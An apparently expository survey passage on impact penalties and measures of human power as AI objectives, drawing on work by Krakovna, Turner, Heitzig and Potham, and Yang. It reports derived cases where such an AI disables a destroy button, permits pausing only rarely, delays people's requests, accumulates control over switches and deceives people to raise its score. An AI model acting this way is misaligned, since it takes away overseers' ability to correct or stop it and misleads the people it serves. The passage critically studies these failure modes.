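Suppose the agent is in the hall, the goal gives a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$. If A, B, C and D are equally likely, the agent should wait to be told whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.04. If A has a probability of 0.7, it should wait only if $p$ exceeds about 0.26, and if A has a probability of 0.9 or above, it should never wait. Like the robot in the original assistance game, this agent keeps its options only while the expected benefit of learning more outweighs the loss from waiting.

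The derivation rewards gains in ability, which AUP penalises. The two seem to conflict because the model assumes that the person will reveal the goal at a time that doesn't depend on what the agent does, so more ability can only help. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that a real agent might use its ability to prevent people from correcting it, or might wander too far away for them to reach it. If so, the formula leaves out a reason to penalise gains in ability.

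### Undoing the right things

The stepwise baseline stops an agent from putting the vase back on the belt, but it also removes good reasons for the agent to undo its own actions. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty. Once the door is open, the vase would break by default, so the agent may as well go straight to the shop without closing it.

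They therefore return to a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the beginning, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. To stop the agent from undoing its task, they suggest rewarding it for every step at which the task remains done. In the example of the vase on the belt, the agent would receive a reward for each step at which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it.

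Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found three problems with this fix. A reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid being switched off, which the penalty on gains was meant to prevent. They concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem.

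Doing nothing is also not always a safe baseline. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that under the stepwise baseline, a car on such a road would not be penalised for spilling coffee on its seats, since the crash would have spilt it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but specifying it requires the designer to know something about driving.

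Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic world almost any movement eventually changes many things, such as the details of next month's weather. An agent that could predict these changes would face a penalty for every action and might do nothing. Lowering the weight on the penalty would let it act, but might also let it cause real damage. Describing the world more coarsely helps somewhat, but the designer must then decide which details to leave out.

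### From gridworlds to language-model agents

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test world with complex dynamics and concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could be used in such worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), using a single random auxiliary goal. Their agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects with modest overhead. This is the best evidence that the approach can work beyond tiny grids, but SafeLife is a simulated game.

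Developers of language-model agents mostly deal with side effects in other ways. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes evaluations in which another model imitates the agent's tools, so that risky actions do no harm, and software that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A common interface lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, although the label is only advisory. A guard that checked only whether an action was reversible would treat deleting one file and deleting an archive alike, which is the weakness that the Box gridworld exposed. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the AUP penalty for language-model agents but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from other evaluators, which need not measure options.

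### Which options, and whose

The main advantage over maximising options is that, once doing nothing incurs no penalty, the agent has no reason to wait in the hall or gather exits it doesn't need. It can still go through a door when its task requires it. The drawback is that the penalty does not encourage the agent to provide options. If a fire starts that the agent did not cause, the fire is part of the baseline, so the penalty gives it no reason to put the fire out. An assistant that maximised a person's options would have a reason to open the door for her.

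Designers who use a penalty must also judge which options matter. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so near-copies of an outcome inflate the penalty just as they inflate a plain count of options. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, and Turner and colleagues suggest choosing auxiliary goals related to the agent's work, such as handling vases or keeping a floor clean. Either method would need some knowledge of what people want, though probably much less than a full account of their goals.

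All three methods also measure only the agent's own options, to which Heitzig and Potham object. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts this with its own design, which rules out actions that are unacceptable for the one in the AI's care before considering other objectives. Protecting the agent's options often protects other people's, since nobody can use a broken vase. But a robot that locks a woman in the hall and keeps the keys loses almost none of its own options. To penalise the robot for locking her in, its designer would have to measure what she can reach.

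## Measuring a person's power by the goals they can attain

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets out an objective based on what people can attain, not on the AI's own options. An AI with this objective tries to increase people's ability to reach their goals, distribute that ability fairly and preserve it over time. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham revised the theory and derived more of it from axioms. The result is the fullest attempt so far to turn Sen's concept of capability, what a person is really able to do or be, into a number that an AI can maximise.

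### The chance of attaining each goal

For each goal $g$ that a person might have, the AI estimates her capability $C^g(s)$ in the current state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ already fulfils the goal, and 0 if the world has ended without fulfilling it. Otherwise it depends on the next state $s'$:

$$C^g(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C^g(s')\right]$$

$C^g$ is therefore the chance that she attains the goal, discounted for delay. The calculation assumes that she acts as she really would if she wanted $g$, with her usual habits and mistakes. If she finds the right exit from the hall 80% of the time and $\gamma_h = 0.9$, her capability for each exit is 0.72. POWER instead assumes the best possible policy for every goal.

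The calculation also depends on what the robot will do, so an exit adds nothing to her capability if the robot could unlock it but never will.

The axioms for this step require that capability depend only on the probabilities of what happens, that it be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and that the AI be able to compute it from one step to the next. Several formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

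### One person's power

The AI then combines her capabilities for all possible goals into her individual power, in bits:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If she can attain any one of $k$ goals for certain and without delay, her power is $\log_2 k$, the same as her empowerment. Here the axioms do force the form of the equation. The most important are:

- **Neutrality.** No goal counts more than any other.
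- **Unreachable goals.** Adding a goal she cannot attain makes no difference.
- **Reliability.** Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises her power.
- **Delay.** Discounting all her capabilities equally never changes which of two situations gives her more power.
- **Composition.** If her situation consists of two independent parts, her power is the sum of her power in each.

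Composition leads to the logarithm and delay to the exponent $\zeta$, while reliability requires $\zeta$ to be greater than 1.

With $\zeta = 1$, the sum would equal the number of goals times her average chance of success, so the measure would rank situations by average goal achievement under an equal prior. The reliability axiom rules this out. Suppose there are only two goals, A and B:

| Chance of attaining A | Chance of attaining B | Average | Power, $\zeta = 2$ |
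|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.29 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

The AI would rather make A certain and B impossible than leave both to chance. Heitzig and Potham defend the axiom with a different case. They argue that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. That seems right, but it gives weaker support for taking away the only chance of B from someone who wants it.

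The suggested value of $\zeta$ is 2, which gives the measure a symmetric range. In a building with four floors, a working lift gives its passenger 2 bits, a stuck lift gives 0, and a lift that goes to a random floor gives −2. Empowerment is 0 for both faulty lifts.

They also prove that individual power is never lower than empowerment in a one-step choice if $\zeta = 1$, each outcome has its own goal and the person makes no mistakes. On the slippery floor described earlier, where each of five actions works 80% of the time, individual power is 2 bits and empowerment is 1.2 bits. If the person makes mistakes, her power can be lower than her empowerment, because mistakes reduce only her power.

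### Adding up people, time and uncertainty

The AI combines everyone's power at a given moment as follows:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The sum has one term for each person. A person's term shrinks as their power grows, so the total depends mostly on people with little power. The axioms behind the sum include a standard principle from welfare economics, that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. Under another axiom, adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged.

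The long-term score then covers the future. For each way things might go, the AI adds up a penalty for every step $k$ from now on. The penalty is larger when people have less power, and later steps count for less:

$$D = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_r^{k}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}$$

The score depends on the average over all the ways things might go:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right]$$

For time and uncertainty, the axioms leave three possible forms each. Heitzig and Potham choose the ones that make the AI avoid uneven power over time and uncertain prospects. The designer then has to set seven parameters:

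| Parameter | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| $\gamma_h$ | Goals that take longer to attain count for more |
| $\zeta$ | Reliably attainable goals count for more |
| $\xi$ | The least powerful people get more protection |
| $\eta$ | Power stays more even over time |
| $\gamma_r$ | People's power in the distant future counts for more |
| $\rho$ | The AI tries harder to avoid uncertainty |
| $\beta_r$ | The AI more consistently takes the action with the best score |

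They keep $\beta_r$ finite on purpose. The measure probably misses some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it completely might sacrifice those.

In a small experiment in the 2025 version, a simulated person stands behind a locked door in a grid, and the robot treats every open cell as a goal she might have. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that the objective can lead a robot to help someone without knowing her goal, though simpler measures of choice had already done this in similar grids. The experiment had only one person and one map, and she never had to give up options permanently.

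### Menus, confirmations and promises

An AI that maximised a person's empowerment would offer her as many items as possible. With this measure, it offers fewer, because she makes more mistakes with a longer menu. If each of $k$ items serves a different goal and she is Boltzmann-rational with parameter $\beta_h$, Heitzig and Potham show that the best length is about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

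With both parameters at 2, this is 6.4:

| Items on the menu | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

The limit depends on $\zeta$ as well as on her mistakes. As $\zeta$ approaches 1, the best length grows without bound, even for someone who often chooses badly. The best length also depends heavily on $\beta_h$, falling to 1.7 items at $\beta_h = 1$ and rising to 54 at $\beta_h = 4$, so the AI needs a good estimate of how carefully she chooses. Because the measure is neutral between goals, the AI has no reason to make sure the six items include the one she wants.

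Mistakes also give the AI a reason to ask for confirmation. In another example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. The robot decides in advance that she must give the same order $k$ times in a row, and starts again if her answers differ. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, her capability is 0.891 for $k = 1$, 0.964 for $k = 2$ and 0.958 for $k = 3$. The robot therefore chooses $k = 2$, one order and one confirmation. In the 2025 version it chose $k = 3$, which adds a second confirmation, because the formula there discounted only the failed rounds.

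The AI also has a reason to make promises. Suppose a robot has two unlabelled buttons, one for outcome A and one for outcome B. A person who wants A can only guess which to press, so her capability is one half for each outcome, which gives her −1 bit of power. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to honouring the labels, she has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham think their AI would come to follow instructions in this way. They argue that a robot that maximised empowerment would not make such promises, because empowerment doesn't depend on what people believe.

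### Exits that close other exits

A robot that maximises the woman's options has a reason to keep her in the hall. Measuring her power by the goals she can attain changes the robot's incentives, because an exit that it will never open then gives her no power.

Suppose she asks for an exit whenever she wants to leave, and the robot commits in advance to opening it with a fixed probability each time. The theory requires every state to belong to some possible goal, so staying in the hall must also count as one. The figures below assume that at each step she is equally likely to want any of the five goals, that she makes no mistakes, and that each outcome lasts forever. Both discount factors are 0.9, $\zeta$ is 2, and $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ are 1.

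| Chance that the robot opens the exit at each request | Her power in the hall | Long-term score $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.08 bits | −3.18 |
| 50% | 1.88 bits | −3.07 |
| 10% | 0.92 bits | −2.86 |
| 0 | 0 bits | −3.32 |

Never opening the exits scores worst, so the robot doesn't keep her in the hall forever. But opening them at once scores second worst. The best policy grants about one request in eight, which keeps her waiting several steps on average. A robot with $\gamma_r = 0$, which counts only her present power, would open the exit immediately.

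Heitzig and Potham expect this kind of delay. They argue that the AI will eventually obey because she could not otherwise attain her goal, although delay lets her keep her power to decide for longer. In their confirmation example, however, the robot has bound itself to obey before she gives the order. Without that commitment, the robot in the hall would score her next position inside higher than her next position in A. Its obedience therefore depends largely on the promise, and it needs a way to make promises that it cannot break.

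In a more extreme case from the 2025 version, the AI can give someone a pill that puts her into a permanent coma. She can attain 100 goals while awake and only one in a coma. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the AI provides the pill only if the chance that she takes it is below about one in a million at each step. Few people would object to that, but the calculation depends only on how many goals she can still attain, so the AI would be just as reluctant to help her take an irrevocable religious vow that left her with equally few.

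### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham also ask whether their AI would let people switch it off. In their model, a person can attain $y$ goals with the AI's help and only $x$ without it. The AI decides whether a pause button and a destroy button work. A working button adds to her power, since pausing or destroying the AI may be among her goals, but she loses the AI's help if she presses it. They conclude that for most parameter values the AI will disable the destroy button, because pressing it would end the AI's help permanently. It will leave the pause button working unless she is too likely to press either button or would lose too much help.

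How much tolerance this leaves depends on how much she relies on the AI. With $y = 100$, $\gamma_r = 0.99$ and $\xi = \eta = \rho = 1$, their equations give the following limits:

| Goals she can attain without the AI | The pause button works if her chance of pressing it at each step is below | The destroy button also works if her chance of pressing it at each step is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9% | 0.08% |
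| 50 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The last column assumes that she presses pause in one step out of a thousand. The limits are low because a working button adds only about one goal to the hundred she already has, while each use may take away dozens. As the AI becomes more useful, it will accept being paused less often. Heitzig and Potham describe their AI as corrigible, meaning that people can correct it, but on these figures a highly capable AI would permit correction only where people hardly ever attempt it.

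They reply that the AI resists only when this increases people's power according to the proposed measure, so it is unclear whether the resistance is undesirable. This would be reassuring if the measure and the AI's model of the world were accurate. But people would most urgently want to destroy the AI if one of these was wrong, and then the AI's estimate of its own usefulness would also be wrong. An AI that overestimates how much it helps has more reason to disable the button.

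As a remedy, they suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will break down or start working against people's power. An AI that expected this might keep the destroy button working, but they don't calculate how large the chance would have to be. A designer could also put the button out of the AI's reach, though the objective would still give the AI a reason to stop people from pressing it.

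The same objective can also lead the AI to gather power for itself. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a robot opens boxes of switches that each control some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands over the readable ones and moves on to the next box, because dealing with the rest would delay its help. It ends up with more switches than the person it serves. It doesn't aim to use them, but it would flip them if that were necessary to open the next box.

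### Bystanders

Helping one person can harm another. To measure how often this happens, Yang and colleagues trained assistants in randomly generated 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. Each grid had a user and a bystander, who each walked to a goal and received a new one after reaching it. Some assistants learned to raise the user's effective empowerment, looking three steps ahead, while others learned to help the user reach her goal.

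An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment over the whole run than with an assistant that acted at random. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of assistant in 100 layouts each and found disempowerment in the following shares:

| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
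| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without being in the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Giving the assistant more abilities did not always increase harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The objective mattered most when the assistant could freeze people. An assistant trained on the user's goal often froze a bystander who came near the user. The empowerment-trained assistant did so less, probably because it assumed the bystander would move at random when estimating the user's options.

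These rates depend on the comparison with random behaviour. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there. A random assistant would sometimes have moved it, so leaving it counted as disempowerment, even though the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant. The rates also include both small and large losses. In other layouts, the assistant clearly caused the harm. For example, one assistant moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there.

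Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They compared it with the user-only assistant in 106 layouts where the user-only assistant disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals.

### Fairness and its price

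An assistant that maximises the sum of people's power could still take away the bystander's last choice if the user gained enough. Suppose the user has 3 bits of power and the bystander has 1, and some action would change these to 5 and 0, raising the sum from 4 to 5. With $\xi = 1$, Heitzig and Potham's measure of combined power, $P$, would fall from 0.68 to −0.04, so their AI would not take the action.

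They prove that if someone with two options loses one, no gain to $k$ other people who also have two options can make up for it, as long as $k \le 2^{\xi}-1$. They connect this to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. At $\xi = 1$, however, this protection holds against only one other person. If two others each go from two options to five, the AI will accept the loss. To protect one person against a million others, $\xi$ would have to be about 20. At that setting, even an unlimited gain to someone with four options would count only about a millionth as much as the same gain to someone with two.

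This protection reduces the user's own options. At $\xi = 1$, an assistant would cut her options from eight to four to raise a bystander's from two to three. This may be right for a public system, but few people would buy a personal assistant that did it. Yang and colleagues found a milder form of the same effect with their equal sum. Neither they nor Heitzig and Potham tested the inequality-averse version with more than one person.

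Aversion to inequality does not always lead to equal shares either. Heitzig and Potham show that the AI divides a resource equally between two people if each unit adds the same number of bits to a person's power. If each unit adds much more than the last, the AI may give the whole resource to one person.

Maximising $P$ can also give the AI a reason to deceive people. In Heitzig and Potham's example, two people each have one goal and can either cooperate or not. If they have accurate beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other doesn't, and their chances of success are one third and 1. If both wrongly expect the other not to cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a chance of three quarters. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, deceiving them this way raises $P$ from −3.32 to −1.83, mostly because it helps the person who was worse off. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for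 any gap between what people believe about one another and what the AI predicts.

A further problem is that each additional person lowers $P$, because everyone with limited power adds a positive term to the sum in it. A couple with eight options each have a $P$ of 2 when $\xi = 1$. If they have a child who also has eight options, $P$ falls to 1.42, and no number of options for the child would raise it above 2. An AI that dropped the dead from its list of people would also improve its score whenever somebody died. The theory avoids this by taking the set of people as fixed, and Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with population ethics when the AI works on a very large scale.

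### What the AI has to know

Heitzig and Potham say that their AI neither knows nor forms beliefs about anyone's actual goals. This is true in that it never tries to work out what a particular person wants today, but it needs three things that each contain assumptions about goals.

This measure needs a set of possible goals. Giving each goal equal weight in the sum is the same as using a uniform prior over goals, so near-copies of a goal inflate the total, just as near-copies of an option inflate a plain count of options. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and propose making every state a goal, so that the designer doesn't have to choose the set.

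That shifts the problem to the model of the world. Suppose a robot can open either a theatre or a clinic, and its model has 16 states for the theatre, one for each seat, and two for the clinic, one for treatment and one for advice. The theatre is then worth 4 bits and the clinic 1, so the robot opens the theatre. If the model instead treats all the seats as one state, the theatre is worth 0 bits and the clinic still 1, so the robot opens the clinic, even though nobody's wishes have changed. Heitzig and Potham list the model's level of detail among the choices that could lead to wishful thinking, and call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail.

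Finally, the AI needs a model of what people would do if they had each goal. To learn this from observation, it must know or guess which goals people had when it watched them. Heitzig and Potham hope to use general data about human goals, such as what language models have learned, instead of data about the individual. The AI would then need to know less about each person, but it may misjudge someone with unusual habits. It could then offer that person a menu of the wrong length, or leave a door closed because it predicts that they would never manage to use it.

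An AI with such a model also has most of what it needs to infer her goals. If it knows that people who want A usually go left and people who want G usually go right, then seeing her go left is evidence that she wants A. The designer can choose to make the AI ignore this evidence, but that makes it less helpful when her wishes are obvious.

### Between empowering and assisting

Heitzig and Potham therefore propose a middle ground. The AI could begin with no view about which goals are more likely and then update a goal prior $w$ as it watches people. Each goal would count according to its current probability:

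$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g w(g)\,C^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If the AI never learns, it ranks situations as before. If it becomes certain that she wants A, only her chance of attaining A matters, and it acts like the robot in an assistance game. How quickly it learns and forgets determines where its behaviour falls between these two cases.

What the AI learns about her goals also affects when it lets her go. Suppose A has probability $w$ and the other four goals, including staying in the hall, share the rest equally. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\gamma_h = 0.9$, A scores higher than the hall with its exits open once $w$ exceeds 0.82. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, $w$ has to exceed 0.98. The more patient the measure, the more certain the AI must be that she wants A before it prefers that she use up her options.

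Forgetting keeps the AI from relying on old evidence. The robot that has time each morning to unlock either the exit to A or the exits to B, C and D should choose A while the probability that A is the person's goal is above one half. Suppose it was 97% sure that her goal was A when she left on a long journey, and each day its beliefs move 10% of the way back to 25% for each goal. It will unlock the exit to A if she returns within ten days, but the other three exits if she is away longer.

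The right speed depends on how often people change their minds, which the AI would have to learn or its designer would have to assume. Heitzig and Potham haven't tested this mixture. They also describe another way to combine the two aims, in which the AI could assist a particular user in the ordinary way, but only through actions that don't lower people's combined power in the long run. The power measure would then limit what the AI could do to everyone else while pursuing the user's goals.
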